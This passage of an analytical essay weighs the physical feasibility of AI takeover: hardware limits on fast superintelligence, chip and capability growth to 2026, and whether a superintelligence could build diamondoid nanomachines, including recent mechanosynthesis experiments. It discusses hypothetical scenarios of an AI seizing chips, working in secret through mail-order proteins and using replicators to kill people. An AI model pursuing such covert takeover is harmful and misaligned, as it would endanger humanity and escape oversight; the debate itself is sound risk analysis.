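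The 10-kilowatt figure is not much of a barrier in any case. By Cannell's account, the million-step machine would give off about as much heat per square metre as a 2021 GPU, which engineers know how to cool. It would think a thousand times faster than a person on half the electricity that Byrnes had called affordable. But nobody has built it. The calculation assumes hardware that stores each connection where it does its computing, as a synapse does. Cannell estimated that on GPUs, just fetching the connections of a brain-sized network from memory would take 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second.

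Yudkowsky and Soares make a bolder claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire about a hundred times a second. They argue that if doing the work of one firing took 1,000 transistor operations, even modern hardware could still run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain.

Critics attacked this passage in late 2025, and one called it an "egregious error". They objected that a single transistor operation does very little, so imitating one neuron might take far more than a thousand of them. Defenders answered that the authors meant a thousand steps in sequence, each of which could use any number of transistors at once. A chip can multiply two numbers in about eight clock cycles, so a thousand cycles is a generous allowance. At least one critic withdrew the objection.

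Another critic calculated that an Nvidia H100 would need a million clock cycles to simulate one step of 7,000 fully connected neurons. But the estimate assumes the chip would multiply two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices, which is 7,000 times as much work as the step requires.

On the defenders' reading, the claim is plausible as an upper limit for a machine designed for the purpose. It does not describe what a present-day GPU could do with a brain-sized network, though the phrase "modern hardware" could easily be misread that way. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person does the computing of 10,000 people, so at Cannell's 10 kilowatts per brain it would use 100 megawatts. It would do a year's thinking in under an hour, but its training runs, chip factories and laboratory experiments would not speed up by the same factor.

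### The record since 2021

Drawing on published estimates of the physical limits of conventional chips, Cannell predicted that the final generation of GPUs would have about 100 times as many transistors as those of 2021 but would be only about three times as energy-efficient. By Nvidia's published specifications, the B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the A100, its leading AI chip in 2021. That is already nearly all of the threefold gain he predicted. The B200 does not refute him, because his limit concerned the transistors and he expected designers to find some further savings in how they arrange them. But it suggests that his estimate was a poor guide to how much more efficient whole chips could become. Even so, a threefold gain is far smaller than the millionfold gain he thinks foom requires.

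In 2023, Habryka offered to bet $1,000 that the computing a dollar buys would double at least every three years for the next six years, but he and Cannell never settled the terms. Cannell later said he should perhaps have accepted a narrow version, because the H100 cost so much more than its predecessor that it gave almost no more computing per dollar. He also said he expected some progress on price even after transistors stop shrinking, so the two men disagree less than the bet suggests.

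The supply of chips has grown about as fast as Cannell expected. In *Brain Efficiency*, he assumed that the computing power added by new chips would triple each year. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. It also estimates, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), that the capacity to run AI agents on all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

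Even the faster of the current growth rates adds only about 3% a week, so an AI could not gain an order of magnitude in computing power within days by waiting for new chips. But the growth has weakened Cannell's estimate of retraining time. If the world's stock of GPUs has kept pace with sales, it is roughly 60 times what it was at the start of 2023, and a training run that would have taken all the world's GPUs ten days then would take about four hours now. An AI would still have to take control of those chips. Cannell foresaw that growth would shorten retraining, and argued that each year of it also makes the rest of civilisation, with its own AIs, harder to overtake.

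AI's abilities have risen faster than its hardware. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (November 2026) tracked the length of tasks that models complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. That is very fast by ordinary standards, but it is less than 5% a week. Much of the progress has come from better training as well as more chips. Task length is not a measure of intelligence, so we can't tell from it whether anyone has achieved the two orders of magnitude that Cannell's readers expected.

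Whether AI is speeding up its own development is less clear. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's article *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October account deserves more weight because it includes measurements. Both accounts could be true if AI now does work that would otherwise require many more people, keeping progress steady when it would have slowed.

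All of these figures concern change over months and years. They count against any view that the brain's efficiency would keep progress slow in the ordinary sense, but Cannell does not hold that view. He expected smooth growth with enormous effects. Evidence for a takeoff within days would be the kind he listed in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*: brain-level performance from much less training than expected, a breakthrough in training across scattered machines, many more GPUs for rent, or faster improvement in chips.

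Cannell also argued that every year without foom makes foom less likely. That is a fair argument against the idea that AI much like today's will suddenly run away, since several more years have now passed without it happening. It is much weaker against Byrnes, who expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. On his account, language models would show a steady trend right up to the breakthrough.

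## Whether a superintelligence could build diamondoid nanomachines

Yudkowsky's takeover scenario works only if diamondoid machines are physically possible, someone can make their parts, a superintelligence can quickly learn how to make them, and the finished machines can do something that ordinary bacteria cannot.

### Drexler's proposal

Drexler described the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and relies on random collisions to make them react. Drexler proposed a molecular-scale factory with gears, belts and arms, in which the arms would press reactive molecules together at exactly the right spot, a process called mechanosynthesis. The factory could also build a copy of itself, so there could soon be a great many of them.

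Heat makes everything at that scale shake, so the arms must be very stiff, and the designs therefore favour diamondoid materials. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the smallest of which is adamantane. Nanotechnology proponents use it for any very stiff, densely bonded solid, including sapphire, which contains no carbon. titotal found the broader usage misleading, but noted that the people who tried to build these machines concentrated on carbon.

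One of Drexler's proposed arms would have 4 million atoms and is meant to place a million molecules per second. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) that a minimal self-copying machine would need at least 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The machine would have two such arms and a simple computer.

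Nobody in this debate has shown that physics forbids diamondoid nanomachines. The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated Drexler in the early 2000s. He argued that guiding a reaction means controlling many atoms around the reacting ones, which requires something very much like an enzyme.

### The attempt to place carbon on diamond

In the early 2000s, Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures, run many assembly operations in parallel and finally build a nanofactory. They hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the project listed was theoretical.

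titotal examined one typical paper, which simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Friction is no help in gripping a single atom, so the tool must form a chemical bond with its cargo and later break it. In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded readily to the diamond, but removing the tip then met a barrier of about 5 eV. Pulling on the tool could supply that much energy. The trouble was that the pair could come away with the tip at a lower cost in energy than staying behind. The carbon failed to stay in four of five runs with a germanium tip, and in every run with a silicon tip. The simulations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met.

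A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation. titotal found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but did not feel qualified to judge.

The only experimental group to join the project was led by Moriarty, who had earlier written a detailed critique of the whole approach. His team began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after about ten months with a few poor images. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and diamond is so hard that it ruins the microscope's tip. Pressing a damaged tip gently into a silicon surface can restore it, but with diamond the team had to repair the tip on a separate metal sample and then move it back. The researchers moved to silicon, where they made a mechanical switch that they could flip with the tip.

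titotal concluded that research on diamond had stalled before anyone placed a single pair of atoms. At the 2023 rate of research, titotal guessed that a nanofactory would take at least 60 years, if it ever came. The field's enthusiasts have been far too optimistic before. Drexler's own rough date was 2015, and Yudkowsky's 1999 guess of 2010 was earlier still.

### Mechanosynthesis since 2023

Some of this record is now out of date. titotal believed that only one group had imaged the atoms of a diamond surface with an atomic force microscope, the instrument these experiments need. *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (2024) presents new images of individual atoms on both bare and hydrogen-coated diamond.

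More important results have come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed carbon atoms on silicon by mechanical force. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally images a surface with a sharp tip. The company reversed the arrangement by lowering a flat silicon chip onto tall molecules standing on another piece of silicon. Each molecule is both a probe for imaging the chip and a tool for changing it. The tool is an adamantane cage, a diamondoid in the chemist's sense, in which a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms.

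To place the pair, the researchers:

1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating, which leaves two reactive sites;
2. strip off the iodine atom that protects the carbon pair;
3. turn off the voltage and push the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the pair, until carbon bonds to silicon;
4. pull the chip away, which breaks the bond between carbon and germanium and leaves the pair on the chip.

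This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team arranged nine carbon pairs in an X and made four-carbon chains by adding a second pair to one already in place. When it built two such chains side by side, the success rates for the steps ranged from 84% to 97%.

In related work at the company, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon the same tool deposited its carbon only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials.

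These experiments weaken titotal's doubt that a germanium tool could reliably release its cargo. On prepared silicon the tool usually does, and the pair then bonds to a second silicon atom, so the whole transfer releases energy. The experiments also count against the strong form of Smalley's objection, since the tool is not an enzyme. Moriarty had told titotal in 2023 that routinely picking up and dropping atoms with a tip was much harder than sliding them around.

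A nanofactory is a very long way off. The carbon experiments took place on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero, in an extreme vacuum. Each tool delivers one pair of atoms, and then the researchers switch to a new tool. Their largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, compared with the 70 million atoms in Freitas's minimal machine. Even with a 97% success rate per placement, the chance of making 100 placements without an error is about 5%, so a factory would need far better reliability or a way to repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a start on repair by picking up stray silicon atoms. The results make the 60-year minimum less certain, but they do not suggest that nanofactories are close at the human rate of research.

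### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, pointed out in the comments on titotal's post that Yudkowsky's scenario does not assume the human rate of research. He accepted that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance of a diamondoid one. He expected that a good enough material would take far less work than diamondoid, even if diamondoid is the best in theory.

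titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed less about physics than their conclusions suggest. Each was at least 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive. For a diamondoid machine, Kokotajlo said 80% and titotal at most 10%, on the grounds that a single unworkable step would ruin the whole process. They also agreed that a galaxy full of superintelligences would succeed within a million years if success was possible at all.

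Kokotajlo took this as a reason to spread his guesses over many orders of magnitude of research effort. He thought a million superintelligences would cover several of those, which might be enough. titotal thought the comparison to a galaxy was misleading because Earth has few laboratories and limited computing power. Exact quantum calculations are too hard for any computer, and good approximations can take weeks on a supercomputer, so an AI would need experiments. If people ran them, the AI would have to work at human speed, and somebody might report it. An automated laboratory would first have to be built by people, which would probably take more than a few years.

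Kokotajlo replied that people would only do the physical work for the AI, and that a superintelligence that already controlled an obedient nation might build the laboratory in a year or two. titotal objected that nanotechnology has to come before the takeover if it is to explain how the takeover happens. Kokotajlo answered that he had not been arguing for that order of events. His 50% estimate therefore doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI works secretly through mail-order proteins.

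The 2026 experiments give some support to both of them. Blue and colleagues could not predict from their calculations which of two bonds would break, because the two were almost equally strong, so they had to test it, as titotal would expect. But their calculations also led them to replace the germanium atom with carbon, which helped turn an unreliable tool into one that never failed in 163 trials. A better designer would presumably have more such ideas and waste fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many it would still need.

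Muireall, another commenter, noted that giving up diamondoid also has a drawback, because the machines would need stiffness to work with atomic precision. With softer materials, parts would drift, steps would sometimes fail, and the machine would need constant repair, much as a cell does. The kind of nanofactory Kokotajlo considers more likely might therefore have less of an advantage over biology. Yudkowsky's defenders add that a superintelligence would have other means of attack.

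### Flesh, diamond and static cling

Yudkowsky joined the discussion in November 2023, writing that he now mostly said "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. titotal answered that the new term was worse. Ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Weak bonds are also useful in assembly, because a tool has to release what it carries.

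titotal then wrote a second post about a claim that Yudkowsky had been repeating for more than 15 years, including in a TED talk. In its usual form, the claim is that van der Waals forces hold proteins together, where a better design would use covalent bonds. Van der Waals forces are very weak attractions between molecules, and Yudkowsky compares them to static cling. In fact, a protein is a chain of covalently bonded atoms. The chain folds into a shape that depends mainly on weaker forces, especially hydrogen bonds, and some proteins have covalent links between the folds as well.

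An organic chemist broadly agreed with titotal but corrected both titotal and Yudkowsky. The chemist said Yudkowsky was right that weak interactions give many proteins their shape, though van der Waals forces are not the main ones. titotal had pointed out that most of the bonds in a protein are covalent, but the chemist thought this count was a poor guide to strength, because many weak bonds together can hold better than one strong one. Load-bearing proteins, such as collagen, have covalent chains running their whole length. The chemist added that a cell can break a damaged protein down into its parts and reuse them, which would be much harder with diamondoid.

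Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, like steel beams joined with sticky tape. He was trying to give a general audience a physical reason why flesh is weaker than diamond. He conceded that bone does not fit this explanation and withdrew one version of the claim. But he still maintained that evolution can reach only designs whose every intermediate step is useful, so it misses many that an engineer could find. He suggested that enzymes able to make diamond might need only three changes to happen at once.

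In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the pseudonymous blogger bhauth argued in response to Yudkowsky that real materials are far weaker than perfect crystals would be in theory, and that carbon fibre is stronger and more reliable than manufactured diamond film. Spider silk and wood are also strong for their weight. One reader added that a material's strength depends largely on how cracks form and spread. Another replied that nanotechnology could control a material's fine structure well enough to make bond strength the limit again. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that such nanotechnology is feasible, which is in dispute.

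bhauth's chemical argument is more damaging. Inside a diamond, every carbon atom bonds to four others. Enzymes can join carbon atoms, but attaching the fourth requires an extremely reactive intermediate that they cannot stabilise. A reader who had asked why enzymes could not do it came to agree that it would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible. The Ottawa experiments fit this account. Their tools carry just such a reactive carbon group, and it survives because the vacuum contains almost nothing for it to react with. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with proteins in a beaker, where water and other molecules would destroy the group. Even if diamondoid machines are possible, his route to them lacks a step that anyone knows how to take.

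### Limits on self-replicating machines

In an earlier post, bhauth argued that any self-copying machine would end up resembling a cell. Its parts would stick together unless it contained liquid, and the liquid would rule out the reactive chemicals needed to make diamond. It would also need flexible enzymes to make its fuel and materials, but these shake too much at ordinary temperatures for a rigid arm to place them precisely. The arms would then be an addition to a working cell, useful for little except building more arms.

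Several readers objected that bhauth considers one change at a time, whereas a good designer might avoid the problems by changing several things together. bhauth also set a demanding standard by asking for a machine superior to all biological life. One reader suggested that biological machinery could do the growing while dry machinery makes the few products that cells cannot. bhauth's argument is strong against a diamond machine that lives like a bacterium, but much weaker against a system that combines the two kinds of machinery.

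Freitas assumed that such machines could exist and asked what would limit their spread. One limit is the supply of materials such as sulphur, which existing designs use so heavily that shortages could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Airborne machines would be more constrained, because air contains almost no silicon or sulphur. Freitas checked three published designs for nanomachine parts. One was 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and the other two were less than 40%. He thought a machine made almost entirely of those four elements would be very difficult to build but possible in theory. Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, which would live on air and sunlight, closely resemble this machine.

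Waste heat is another limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules. At that rate, machines would need about 20 months to convert all life on Earth into copies of themselves without warming the planet by more than 4°C. Faster conversion would produce more warming and be easier to detect. This helps answer the fear that runaway machines could consume the biosphere in hours, but Yudkowsky's machines only have to kill people. A milligram of machinery for every person on Earth would weigh about eight tonnes. By Freitas's figure, building it would release less energy than a one-gigawatt power plant produces in 15 minutes.

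### Whether efficiency matters

That calculation also bears on Cannell's objection to nanotechnology. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argued that cells are already nanomachines and that they use close to the minimum possible energy to build things. If he is right, an artificial replicator could not do the same work with much less energy.

Freitas partly agrees. He estimated that living things use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, compared with the 100 that Drexler expected from a straightforward nanofactory, and he doubted that early nanomachines would be much more efficient than enzymes. But 38 megajoules is close to the energy that plants store in their tissues, so the figure leaves out most of the energy they waste. Drexler also thought that nearly reversible machines might release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, though Freitas knew of no design that could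 achieve this. As with the brain, the answer depends on whether the comparison includes reversible machines.

How well a replicator competes also depends on how much energy it captures, not just on how efficiently it builds. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that artificial plants with leaves as efficient as solar cells could crowd out real plants. They could do so even if each leaf took more energy to build than a real one, provided it captured enough extra energy to make up for it.

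For a weapon, efficiency matters even less. A fighter jet uses far more energy than a falcon, but that does not make it a worse weapon. A commenter on bhauth's reply to Yudkowsky accepted that bacteria may be near several thermodynamic limits but saw no reason why something else could not outcompete them. Cannell's claim is a good argument against machines that would outgrow all other life just by building more efficiently. It does not address whether a machine could survive outdoors, spread, and get past the immune system. The danger would depend on those abilities, which nobody can estimate without a design.
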